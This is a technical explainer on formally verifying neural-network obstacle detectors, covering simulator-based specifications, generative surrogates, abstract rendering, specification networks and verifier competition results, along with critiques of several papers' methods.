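The same rule gives 2,626 images at 5 by 5, but the paper reports 2,672, which is probably a mistake. At 3 by 3, the rule gives all 512 images, which matches the combined size of the training and test sets.

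If these really were all the images, no solver was needed. Running the 7-by-7 network once takes about 1,500 multiplications, so checking all 19,650 images takes about 29 million. A laptop can do that in well under a second, while z3 took over seven minutes.

However, the formula printed in the paper appears to cover far more. It requires each pixel to be 0 or 1 and at least one pixel in the danger zone to be white, but the printed part doesn't limit the number of obstacles to three. Such a limit could be in the lines of the file that the paper omits, but the paper's text also describes the possible images only by the condition that each pixel is 0 or 1. On that reading, the images covered come from a space of 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion. Running the network on all of them at a trillion multiplications per second would take more than nine days, so the seven-minute check is much faster. That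 reading would also mean that a network trained on 500 images, perhaps none with more than three obstacles, handles any number of them.

At 5 by 5, enumeration is competitive with z3 on either reading, since there are only 2²⁵ black-and-white images, about 34 million. Unlike the solver, it runs the actual network, including the chip's rounding errors. The solver's main advantage is that it can handle grey images, which are too numerous to list. The bound-propagation proof for the nine-pixel detector covers every shade of grey, but the toy experiments used only black and white.

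The project's web page, *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, does not include the files that could have settled the question. It lists the experiments only as "coming soon", with work on larger images in progress.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

The 2019 and 2020 versions of the CAMUS paper label the query's output condition differently, and the results help to settle which label is correct. The solvers returned "unsatisfiable", so no obstacle image makes output 0 greater than output 1. If output 0 stood for "obstacle", as the 2020 label implies, the network would never raise the alarm on an obstacle image, which is hardly believable after 2,000 passes through the training data. So the 2019 label must be right, provided the printed lines are the ones the researchers ran.

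The danger zone is defined as the "bottom half" of the image. All three image sizes have an odd number of rows, so it is also unclear whether the zone includes the middle row. A proof for the bottom three rows of a 7-by-7 image does not cover an obstacle in the fourth row from the bottom.

Contradictory input conditions are more dangerous because they produce a proof for any network. Suppose an engineer copies the query for the absence property, adds the line "a = 1 or b = 1 or c = 1", and forgets to delete the lines that set a, b and c to 0. No image satisfies both conditions, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" immediately, even for a detector that never raises the alarm.

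Two quick tests catch most such mistakes. The first removes the output condition. The query should then be satisfiable, and the solver's solution should look like an obstacle image. The second replaces the detector with one that always returns −1. The query for the presence property should then be satisfiable too. If either test returns "unsatisfiable", the original proof is not evidence that the detector works.

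### Writing the property itself

A better language can prevent some of these errors. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, present an open-source tool in which the engineer writes the property itself, without negating it, and a program translates it for several verifiers. In CAISAR's notation, the presence property for nine pixels would look roughly like this:

```
goal presence:
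  let nn = Model.read_model "detector.onnx" in
  forall x. Vector.has_length x 9 →
  (forall i. 0 ≤ i < 9 → 0.0 .≤ x[i] .≤ 1.0) →
  (x[6] .≥ 1.0 ∨ x[7] .≥ 1.0 ∨ x[8] .≥ 1.0) →
  (nn @@ x)[0] .> 0.0
```

The expression nn @@ x applies the network to the image, and pixels 6, 7 and 8 are the bottom row.

CAISAR also handles a mismatch of units, which Alberti and colleagues call the embedding gap. Programs often rescale inputs before passing them to a network, and the network file doesn't record this. One ACAS Xu property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500, but in the network's own units the limit is about 3.99. A query that used 1,500 would therefore check a limit several hundred times too loose. The same problem can arise with camera images, where a brightness of 1 is pure white on a scale from 0 to 1 but almost black on a scale from 0 to 255.

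The tool adds the rescaling to the network as extra operations, so the whole specification can use the original units. This makes verification harder. PyRAT, one of the verifiers, settled six of the ten ACAS Xu properties in their usual form but only two with the rescaling included. It ran out of time on the rest.

Sending the same property to several verifiers also revealed errors in the verifiers. With the rescaling included, maraboupy, the Python version of a verifier called Marabou, returned counterexamples to three properties that hold. On a fourth property, its result contradicted Marabou's even without the rescaling, which Alberti and colleagues suspect was due to a difference in numerical precision. An engineer who had used only maraboupy to check the first three might have retrained a network that already satisfied them.

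Users can write properties in CAISAR that no available verifier can prove or disprove. When Alberti and colleagues tried to check whether two networks always give nearly the same output, every verifier timed out. CAISAR also cannot directly handle formulas that mix "for every" with "there exists". Some of the features it adds have since become part of the common standard, VNN-LIB. According to Roy and colleagues, VNN-LIB 2.0 allows several networks in one query. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition used this format.

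### What verifiers can handle now

Specialised verifiers have become much more powerful than the general solvers used in CAMUS. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track of the 2026 competition, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems with no incorrect results. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

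A deliberately simple entry searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and gives up if neither works. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Basic tools can therefore expose many unsafe networks, but most of the proofs needed branching or other refinements.

Rounding causes problems even for the judges. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore stopped accepting a near miss as evidence against another tool's proof in 2026. A developer of an obstacle detector can avoid most such disputes by requiring a margin larger than the rounding error.

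The competition's networks are also far larger than the toy detectors. The largest has 138 million parameters and processes ordinary colour photographs. One benchmark uses a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, and another generates pictures of a vehicle ahead from five numbers.

The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. In a small region around one photograph, many ReLUs stay on or stay off for every image, so the verifier never has to split them into on and off cases. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but fewer of its ReLUs stay fixed, which makes the same property harder to prove.

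The presence property needs much larger regions than these. None of the image benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe lets the pixels vary freely over their full range. The control problems that cover every possible input have only two to six input variables, and the logic puzzles have up to 100. In a 28-by-28 image with one-pixel obstacles, each of the 392 boxes for the presence property fixes one pixel and leaves the other 783 free to vary between 0 and 1.

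## Can a simulator or an image generator define what an obstacle looks like?

The pixels in a photograph of a street do not vary independently. If a pedestrian steps to the left, hundreds of pixels change together, in a way that depends on the pedestrian, the light and the camera. A region that fixes one pixel and leaves the other 783 free does not capture this dependence, so almost every image in it is noise. CAMUS, the framework behind the toy detectors, describes images by the scenes that produce them.

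Carmakers increasingly train and test their networks on simulated images. A simulator is a function g that takes a scene description s and returns an image g(s). The description lists settings such as the shape of the road, the weather, and the number and positions of the pedestrians. In a realistic simulator it may contain thousands or even millions of numbers. Nobody can write down which images show a pedestrian, but anyone can look up the pedestrians' positions in s. Girard-Satabin and colleagues therefore state the property over scenes:

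for all s in S: Φ(s, f(g(s))),

where S is the set of all scenes and Φ is the requirement. If S₊ contains the scenes with an obstacle in the danger zone and S₋ those without one, the presence and absence properties become

for all s in S₊: f(g(s)) > 0

for all s in S₋: f(g(s)) < 0.

An image belongs to the presence region if some scene in S₊ produces it. This definition avoids the circularity of using a perfect detector to define what a pedestrian looks like, because the proof starts from the scene, where the obstacle's position is already known.

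It also helps with combinations that no test engineer thinks of. If the colour of a truck and the brightness of the sky are both settings, S automatically includes a white truck against a bright sky, but it includes an overturned truck only if the simulator can draw one.

One difficulty is that s also includes pedestrians the camera cannot see. If a lorry completely hides a pedestrian, the image is the same with and without that person, so no detector can give the two scenes different signs. A fairly simple remedy is to have the simulator render the scene twice, with and without the pedestrian, and count the pixels that change. Somebody still has to choose how many pixels must change, and by how much, before the pedestrian counts as visible.

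### A simulator with one setting

The smallest useful example is a column of three pixels, a, b and c from top to bottom, with c as the danger zone. A white obstacle one pixel tall slides from the top (s = 0) to the bottom (s = 2). Each pixel is as bright as the share of it that the obstacle covers:

a = ReLU(1 − s)

b = 1 − |s − 1|

c = ReLU(s − 1).

Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), this simulator is itself a small ReLU network. Suppose the detector must raise the alarm once half of the obstacle is in the danger zone (s ≥ 1.5) and stay silent while none of it is (s ≤ 1). One detector that works is

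f(x) = 2b + 4c − 2.5.

Connecting the simulator to the detector gives f(g(s)) = 2s − 2.5 for every s from 0 to 2. The score is at least 0.5 when s ≥ 1.5 and at most −0.5 when s ≤ 1, so both properties hold with a margin of 0.5. The verifier searches over one number instead of three pixel values. With real images, the search could shrink from hundreds of thousands of pixel values to a handful of settings.

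The guarantee applies only to images that g can produce. A grey obstacle at the bottom, with a brightness of 0.5, gives a = b = 0 and c = 0.5, and the detector misses it with a score of −0.5. The theorem is still true because this simulator produces only white obstacles.

If g is too complicated for a verifier, an engineer can instead compute lower and upper limits for each pixel and check the detector on the resulting box. For s between 1.5 and 2, b lies between 0 and 0.5, and c lies between 0.5 and 1. The lowest score in this box is −0.5, at b = 0 and c = 0.5, so the proof fails. But no position of the white obstacle produces that image, because b + c = 1 for every s in this range.

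Cutting the range of s into smaller pieces solves the problem. The lowest score is 0.25 for s from 1.5 to 1.625, 0.5 for s from 1.625 to 1.75, and 0.5 for s from 1.75 to 2, which proves the presence property.

### Recovering the scene from the image

CAMUS also splits the driving system into a perception part p, which estimates the scene from the image, and a decision part r, which chooses an action based on that estimate. Ideally, p(g(s)) = s for every scene. As small errors are usually harmless, Girard-Satabin and colleagues relax this to

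for all s in S: ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε.

The perception part can also ignore irrelevant settings and recover only, say, the number and positions of the pedestrians. Developers would then need to prove p only once and could check r separately for each country's traffic rules. Checking r is much easier because it has only a few, named inputs, as in ACAS Xu.

The relaxed requirement is enough for an alarm. Suppose the system must warn of every obstacle within 20 metres, and p recovers distances to within half a metre. If r raises the alarm whenever the recovered distance is at most 20.5 metres, the alarm always sounds for an obstacle within 20 metres and never sounds for one beyond 21 metres. Between those distances, in a band 2ε wide, it may or may not sound.

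However, ε cannot be as small as we like. If two scenes produce the same image, p returns the same estimate for both, and that estimate has to be within ε of each, so the scenes can be at most 2ε apart. The relaxed requirement lets scenes share an image, as Girard-Satabin and colleagues say, but only within that 2ε limit. To a single camera, a child nearby and an adult further away can look almost the same size, and a hidden pedestrian could be almost anywhere behind the lorry.

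### No renderer in the CAMUS experiment

The toy experiment tested very little of this. Its formula contained only the network and the rules about white pixels. It did not include a scene description, g, or the Python script that served as the "simulator". The researchers also left out the split between perception and decision because they considered it unnecessary for such a simple problem.

They left the encoding of a simulator to future work, and warned that a solver would need a fairly detailed description of the simulator's inner workings. The experiment is therefore not evidence that a solver can check a network through a renderer. Encoding the renderer is the hard part of the proposal, because a renderer has to divide by distances and work out which surfaces hide others.

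### Training a network to draw runways

One way around this is to train a second network to imitate the renderer. Sydney Katz (not Guy Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues did so for an aircraft taxiing along a runway in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). Their problem doesn't include obstacles, but the same construction works for them.

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B moving at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing. Its state consists of its sideways distance from the centre line and its heading error. The steering network estimates both from a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle.

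Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from the same 200 metres of one runway, and used them to train a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). A cGAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces an image for a given state, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from recorded ones. The generator also receives two random numbers, called latent variables, which are meant to capture differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

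Most verifiers could not handle this generator's structure, so the researchers trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 units to copy the generator. They connected the copy to the steering network. The combined network has four inputs, two for the state and two latent variables, instead of 128 pixels.

Katz and colleagues divided the possible states into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to find the lowest and highest steering angle in each. They used these limits to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway if its initial heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that it settles near the centre line within 16 seconds if it starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees.

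The proof covers every image the generator can draw with latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. The original range was −1 to 1, but the first verification results showed that images near the edge often had visible defects. Excluding those images is reasonable because a badly distorted picture isn't a picture of a runway, and the narrower range hardly affected how well the generator matched the training images. Still, the researchers changed the specification after seeing the results, which is much like raising the brightness threshold until the proof succeeds.

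### Images the generator cannot draw

The generator has four inputs, so its images form a set of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. Almost any small change to one of these images, even slight noise in one pixel, therefore produces an image that the proof does not cover.

To measure how much this matters, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image the generator could produce to each training image. They did not expect exact matches, so the theorem may not cover even the training images. But the closest images were quite similar. In the worst case, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle.

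Another generator, which the researchers trained directly against the discriminator, did much worse. It seemed to draw only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line, a common failure called mode collapse. A proof using this generator could have succeeded without covering any image with a dash in view. Neither generator covers other weather or times of day, which they left to future work.

### A vehicle at a chosen distance

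In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), Cai, Fan and Bak applied this method to an obstacle. A requirement about all images of a car 5 metres ahead has no precise mathematical meaning, so they replace it with one about all images that a particular generator can produce for that distance. They add that proving this second requirement does not guarantee safety in the real world.

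Cai and Bak, with Ali Arjomandbigdeli, also turned such generators into a benchmark for the verification competition. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, the generator takes a distance and four latent variables and produces a 32-by-32 or 64-by-64 pixel image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. Together, the two networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, depending on the version.

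The property restricts the five inputs to small ranges and requires the estimated distance to stay within a slightly larger range around the same centre. This is the relaxed CAMUS requirement for a scene with one relevant setting. For example, if the requested distance is between 9.9 and 10.1 metres and the estimate is always between 9.8 and 10.2 metres, the error is at most 0.3 metres.

But the network that estimates the distance is the generator's own discriminator. If the generator drew every vehicle two metres too far away and the discriminator had learned the same error, the property would hold even though every estimate was wrong by two metres. The benchmark was designed to test generative networks, so this is not a flaw for that purpose. A safety case would need a separately trained detector and evidence that the generator draws vehicles at the right distance. That evidence is needed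 because a trained generator has only learned to place a car at approximately 5 metres, whereas a conventional simulator is explicitly programmed to place it there.

The benchmark also has no images of an empty road, because the generator always draws a vehicle. The absence property could therefore cover only distant vehicles here.

### Emergency braking with generated images

Cai and colleagues used similar generators to test whether a car brakes in time for a stopped vehicle. They divided the distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells, and allowed each latent variable to vary by only ±0.01. With the simpler of their two generators and 20 braking decisions per second, they proved 2,669 cells safe, found crashes in 3,463 and left 3,868 unresolved.

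Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all the remaining cells with the same generator. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours of computation on a graphics processor. Most of these crashes are due mainly to the car's limited braking rather than to the images. The car slows by at most 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. A crash is unavoidable for about 32% of the combinations of distance and speed, even with perfect detection.

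The generator's images were poor, scoring 0.449 against the simulator's own images on a common measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1. Akinwande and colleagues therefore trained a different kind of generator, called a stochastic world model. They recorded the simulator's distance, lighting and weather settings for each training image and trained the generator to reproduce the image from them. This ties the distance shown in the image to the true distance much more directly than training against a discriminator does. For colour images, the new generator scored 0.823 with 29,000 parameters, while an older one scored 0.489 with 3.86 million.

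A simulator's latent variables stand for physical conditions, so a range of latent values corresponds to a range of lighting and weather. In a cGAN, the latent variables are random numbers without a physical meaning, so it is hard to say which conditions a range such as ±0.01 covers.

With the new generator, Akinwande and colleagues proved 4,677 of the 10,000 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. The other 1,825 remained unresolved, including 1,822 they had not yet analysed. To get these results, they replaced the benchmark's original distance estimator with a simpler one. In a separate comparison, they proved 120 cells safe in about ten hours with the simpler estimator but only 10 with one of the original size. However, the simpler estimator had an average error of 0.384 metres, compared with 0.166 metres for the larger one. Developers who want a proof may therefore be tempted to use a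 less accurate detector.

A counterexample from a trained generator needs inspection because it has at least three possible causes. The detector may have missed a clearly drawn vehicle, the generator may have drawn an unrecognisable smear, or the generator may have drawn a clear vehicle at the wrong distance. Only the first is clearly the detector's fault. If the latent variables have physical meanings, an engineer can set the original simulator to the same distance, light and weather and see whether the detector fails again. There is no equivalent check for a cGAN's random numbers.

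### Guaranteed limits for each pixel

The other approach is to keep a renderer and compute how far each pixel can change. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses a very simple renderer that pastes each object onto a background as a cut-out. Estornell, Jung and Everett chose it partly because a trained generator may not cover all the images the system can encounter in practice.

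Their method moves and rotates each cut-out separately. For a range of positions or angles, it computes a lower and an upper limit for each pixel's value. They tested it on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a pendulum and moving an arm with two joints. A cut-out pedestrian on a street photograph would fit the same scheme, but it would be a crude model because a person can also turn around, bend down and cast a shadow.

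*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes such limits for far more realistic scenes, rendered with Gaussian splatting. A scene consists of many soft, partly transparent blobs of colour, called Gaussians, which a program fits to images of a real or simulated place. The renderer projects each Gaussian onto the image, calculates how strongly it covers each pixel, and blends the colours from front to back.

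Their program, AbstractSplat, follows the same steps with a range of camera positions instead of one. Two steps needed new methods. The program approximates the inverse of the matrix that describes a Gaussian's shape with a series of additions and multiplications, and guarantees a limit on the error. It also compares pairs of Gaussians instead of sorting them by distance, because a small camera movement can change which Gaussian is in front. In an example with three Gaussians, the pairwise comparisons lowered the upper limit for one pixel's red value from 0.6526 to 0.575, while the highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

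The limits are much looser for full scenes. In the table, the gap is the distance between a pixel's lowest and highest colours, averaged over the image. A gap of 0 means every colour is known exactly, and 1.73 means every pixel could be anything from black to white. The sampled gap comes from rendering the scene at random camera positions within the range.

| Scene | Gaussians | Image size | Camera shift (scene units) | Time | Guaranteed gap | Sampled gap |
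|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego bulldozer | 56,989 | 80 × 80 | 0.1, all directions | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 72 × 72 | 2, one direction | 246 s | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Garden | 524,407 | 100 × 100 | 0.05, one direction | 306 s | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | 200 × 200 | 0.002, all directions | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Airport | 878,217 | 160 × 160 | 0.5, all directions | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |

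The true gap lies between the last two columns, because sampling can miss the extremes. In the garden, the guaranteed gap is almost 14 times the sampled one. In 10 of the 13 tests of this kind that Li and colleagues report, the limits for at least one pixel allowed almost any colour.

Such gaps would be a serious problem for a verifier. In the competition's tests on small colour photographs, a change of up to 2/255 per colour value corresponds to a gap of about 0.027, and even the winning verifier could not settle every case. The tree stump's gap is more than four times 0.027, and the garden's is about 40 times.

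Cutting the camera's range into smaller pieces narrows the gap, but slowly. For a wider camera movement among the pine trees, going from 100 pieces to 200 reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

Long, thin Gaussians in the scene also make the limits much looser, because their matrices are almost impossible to invert. In one example, an entry known to within about 1% became a range from 37.9 to 51.9 after inversion. Li and colleagues retrained the bulldozer scene with a penalty on thin Gaussians and got visibly tighter limits. This repair is sensible, but it changes g and therefore the set of images that a later proof would cover.

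An older method computes limits for scenes made of triangles, but only for changes in the camera's position, not its direction. AbstractSplat handles both and was about 2 to 14 times as fast in most comparisons, but its limits were often looser on average for larger movements. In one view of the pine trees, the gap was 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the older method.

### From pixel limits to obstacles

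AbstractSplat can also vary the scene while the camera stays still. Li and colleagues changed the colour of two trees, moved them by a metre and made them more transparent, and computed pixel limits for each change. A presence property needs the same kind of calculation. An engineer could mark the Gaussians that make up a pedestrian, move them through the danger zone and use a verifier to check whether the score stays above 0.

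Li and colleagues did not connect their pixel limits to a detector. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark connects pixel limits to an image classifier, using a dense cloud of measured points as the scene, but it covers only tiny camera movements. Abstract rendering allows much larger movements, but its limits may be too loose for a proof.

Trained generators can have pixel limits too. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel by solving two small optimisation problems, and its examples include an emergency braking system. However, its generator draws only one image for each state, so the limits cover different distances but not different weather at the same distance.

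If a verifier proves a property for a box of pixel limits, the result covers every image the renderer can produce in that range, plus many that it can't. Covering the extra images helps a little, because a real camera's noise may produce some of them. But it also makes counterexamples less reliable, because a counterexample may be an image the renderer can't produce, like the one with b = 0 and c = 0.5 in the three-pixel column, which matches no position of the white obstacle. To check whether a counterexample is real, the engineer has to search for a camera position or scene that makes the detector fail in the original renderer. If the search finds nothing, the engineer can only cut the range into smaller pieces and run the verifier again.

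## Can a second trained network define what an obstacle looks like?

A simulator defines only the obstacles built into it. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) proposes a definition that works directly on photographs. Its example is a network that controls a car and must brake whenever a stop sign appears ahead. As with pedestrians, a formula that identified stop signs from pixels would already be a detector, so there would be no need to train one.

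Xie and colleagues therefore train a second network to recognise stop signs and use its output in place of the missing formula. They call it a specification network. Suppose h is a specification network trained to give a positive score to images with an obstacle in the danger zone. The presence property then becomes

for all x: if h(x) > 0, then f(x) > 0.

This is a statement about two fixed functions, so a verifier can check it. The absence property would require f(x) < 0 whenever h(x) < 0.

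No detector is likely to satisfy both rules, because two separately trained networks will almost never change sign at the same images. This specification therefore needs an undecided band too. It might require an alarm when h(x) is at least 1 and silence when h(x) is at most −1.

### Two networks in one formula

In the nine-pixel world, where a, b and c make up the danger zone, suppose that training has produced these two networks:

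f(x) = 1/2 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

h(x) = a + b − 0.8.

The engineer writes out the equations for both networks, using the same pixel variables, and adds the constraints h(x) > 0 and f(x) ≤ 0. For f(x) to be 0 or less, the ReLU must output at least 1/2, so a + b is at most 1/2. But h(x) > 0 requires a + b to be above 0.8. No image meets both conditions, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the property.

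The combined formula contains the same kinds of constraint as before, only more of them, so Xie and colleagues could build their tool on the existing verifier Marabou. They mainly had to extend its input language and keep track of which variable belongs to which network. Their main theorem also has an error involving negation. As printed, the property holds if its negation is *satisfiable*, but they clearly mean "unsatisfiable".

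Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, also use extra networks in specifications, but they build them by hand to express a condition exactly. For the nine pixels, such a network could compute max(a, b, c) − 1/2. Checking f against it would give the counterexample c = 1 with a = b = 0, because f ignores pixel c. The proof above succeeded because the trained h also ignores c. Exact construction is better where it is possible, but somebody has to write down the condition, and nobody can do that for a stop sign.

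### Restricting the check to familiar images

A counterexample made of noise is of little use to an engineer. Xie and colleagues filter such images out with an autoencoder, a network r trained to reproduce its input. An autoencoder usually reproduces images similar to its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly. The property P then has to hold only where the reproduction is close:

for all x: if every pixel of r(x) is within ε of the same pixel of x, then P holds for x.

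They compared digit classifiers with and without this condition. The property required that whenever the classifier chooses a certain digit, its score for that digit exceeds the average of the others by a set amount. Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to the original data. With it, the two examples they show look much more like digits. This is encouraging, but the comparison rests on a few selected pictures.

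For an obstacle detector, the filter could exclude images of real obstacles. If the autoencoder was trained on few images of white trucks against a bright sky, it might reproduce the sky without the truck. The filter would then exclude the image, and the detector could miss the truck without violating the property. Before relying on such a proof, an engineer should measure how many real obstacle photographs pass the filter.

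### 2,200 checks and 50 proofs

Xie and colleagues tested three properties on two sets of images, handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They shrank the traffic signs to 16 by 16 pixels and used the first ten of the 43 types. The networks were small. For the property closest to obstacle detection, the traffic sign classifier had three hidden layers of 12 units each, and the specification network had three hidden layers of five units each. With five repetitions, they ran 2,200 checks, each limited to 30 minutes on a laptop.

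| Property | Checks | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If h detects class c, f chooses c | 100 | counterexamples, one timeout | proved every time |
| If the image is familiar and f chooses c, f is confident | 2,000 | counterexamples | counterexamples |
| f and h give nearly the same outputs | 100 | counterexamples | counterexamples |

All 50 proofs therefore concern one property on one set of images. Xie and colleagues did not train their networks to satisfy any of the properties, so the many counterexamples are unsurprising. The proofs are harder to explain, because they cover noise as well as traffic signs, and two separately trained networks would have to respond compatibly to all of it. The researchers believe the low resolution explains the proofs.

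Another possible explanation is that some of the specification networks never detect anything. The property would then be vacuously true, meaning that it would hold for every detector, as it does when the input conditions contradict each other. This would happen, for example, with the specification network h(x) = a + b − 3, whose score can never rise above −1. Training could produce such a network, because a very small network trained to pick out one of ten equally common signs could be right 90% of the time by always answering "no".

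The digit checks that produced counterexamples were not vacuous, because each counterexample is an image in which h detected the digit. A proof provides no such image, and Xie and colleagues report no separate check that their traffic sign networks give a positive output for at least one image. They published the specification networks, so anyone could use a solver to look for such an image.

One such image would show that the proof isn't completely empty, but the image might be noise. Running h on labelled photographs of obstacles is more informative. If h detects 95% of them, the property doesn't constrain f on the other 5%.

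### A definition attached to the detector

Driving networks can have millions of neurons, so it is hard to encode even one as a formula. In 2020, Cheng, Huang and colleagues avoided most of this work for a network developed by Audi in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. The network takes a camera image and computes the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. One of the rules they wanted to prove was that the network never produces an output that would steer the car far to the left when the road bends to the right.

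When they let every pixel vary over its full range, the verifier always returned counterexamples that experts rejected as unrealistic, such as images without any texture. They therefore started the proof at a layer close to the output. Let v be the list of numbers that this layer produces for an image. The method has four steps:

1. Label training images according to whether the road bends to the right.
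2. Train a small network, called a characterizer, to answer the same question from v.
3. Record the range of values that v takes over the training images, and call the resulting set S.
4. Use a verifier to search S for a v that makes the characterizer answer "yes" and the remaining layers suggest steering far to the left.

If the search proves that no such v exists, the rule holds for every image that the characterizer recognises and whose v lies in S. The verifier can skip the earlier layers because an image affects the output only through v.

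The simplest S records a minimum and maximum for each neuron, for example −0.1 and 0.6. Like separate limits for each pixel, these ranges often allow combinations of values that never occur, so Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons.

A new image may produce a v outside S, so a monitor has to check for this while the car is driving. If a neuron with a recorded range of −0.1 to 0.6 reaches 0.9, the monitor raises a warning because the proof does not cover that image.

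Cheng and colleagues used images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway to prove the rule about steering far to the left. The proof assumes that the characterizer is correct and that the monitor raises no warning. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends to the right, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault.

The characterizer may also make mistakes. Let γ be the probability that an image shows the relevant situation and the characterizer fails to recognise it. The proof then gives a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ, if the network also behaves safely on the training images that the characterizer gets wrong.

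For a rare obstacle, the share of obstacle images that the characterizer misses is more useful than this number, which is computed over all images. Suppose 2% of images show a pedestrian in the danger zone and the characterizer misses 5% of those. Then γ is 0.1% and the guarantee is 99.9%, even though the proof doesn't cover 5% of the pedestrian images.

For traffic in neighbouring lanes, the characterizer did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the network had discarded this information before the late layers because choosing a path did not require it. An obstacle detector should keep more information about obstacles, but possibly only about those it recognises. If its late layers produce the same v for a white truck against a bright sky as for an empty road, no characterizer can distinguish the two, and the monitor would not help because that v is ordinary.

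### Definitions from captioned photographs

A characterizer needs labelled images for every situation. Vision-language models, which learn from captioned photographs, could reduce the labelling. One such model, CLIP, turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, or vectors, that point in similar directions when the text fits the image. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP to define concepts such as "wheels", "metallic" and "ears".

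They represent a concept by the average direction of several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object". They then learn a linear map from the late features of an image classifier, ResNet18, to CLIP's list of numbers. A specification can compare two concepts, for example:

if f predicts "truck", then "wheels" fits the image better than "ears".

The final part of this classifier is a single linear layer, so the solver checks only linear conditions and takes at most a few seconds. As in the Audi study, the proof covers only the part after the late features.

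The example above tests whether the classifier had a plausible reason for predicting "truck", but not whether it misses trucks. A presence property needs the reverse implication, such as "if 'pedestrian' fits the image better than 'empty road', the alarm sounds". The specification language can express this, but the published results cover only the first direction.

Mangal and colleagues found that their properties held only in small regions. They divided the features of truck images into 11 boxes and those of car images into 10. Every specification held in three of these boxes, but each of the three contained only a single point, so the proof for each box covered no more than running the network once on that point would have.

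The linear map can also carry the classifier's mistakes into the definition. In one example, ResNet18 labelled a plane as a ship. CLIP labelled the plane correctly when it processed the photograph directly, but labelled it as a ship when it received ResNet18's features through the map. A specification based on those features would therefore also treat the image as a ship.

Several of the same researchers later tried using concepts to warn of likely errors instead of to prove safety. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) compare the concepts in a new image with the patterns typical of correct and incorrect answers. They report detecting about 80% of errors, but their table gives a total detection rate of 16.3% for ordinary misclassifications and at least 50% for every individual class. These figures cannot all be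 right, and even a correct total would be imprecise because the test included only about 40 misclassified images.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues recommend using large general-purpose models as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles". One of those colleagues is Neider, who helped to introduce specification networks. The paper calls for independent tools to check a model's output wherever someone can state formally what a correct output is, but nobody can do that for the question of whether a photograph shows a pedestrian.

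### Obstacles that both networks miss

A proof that f raises the alarm whenever h detects an obstacle does establish something about real obstacles. Any obstacle that f misses must be one that h misses too, so

miss rate of f ≤ miss rate of h,

for any collection of obstacle images in the input region. If h misses 1% of the obstacles in a representative test set, f misses at most 1% of them.

However, an engineer could run f on the same test set and get a miss rate at least as low without proving anything. The proof is more useful if one exceptionally well-tested specification network serves many detectors, or if developers retrain f often and cannot repeat expensive road tests each time.

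The proof also cannot reveal an obstacle that both networks miss. In the nine-pixel example, a white obstacle at c scores −0.5 on f and −0.8 on h. The presence property holds as written, yet the detector misses every obstacle that appears only in that pixel.

Xie and colleagues recommend training h on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture and training settings. They also suggest public collections of specification networks, or reference networks from regulators and inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV. In their own digit experiments on the class property, however, both networks had the same architecture, with three hidden layers of ten units.

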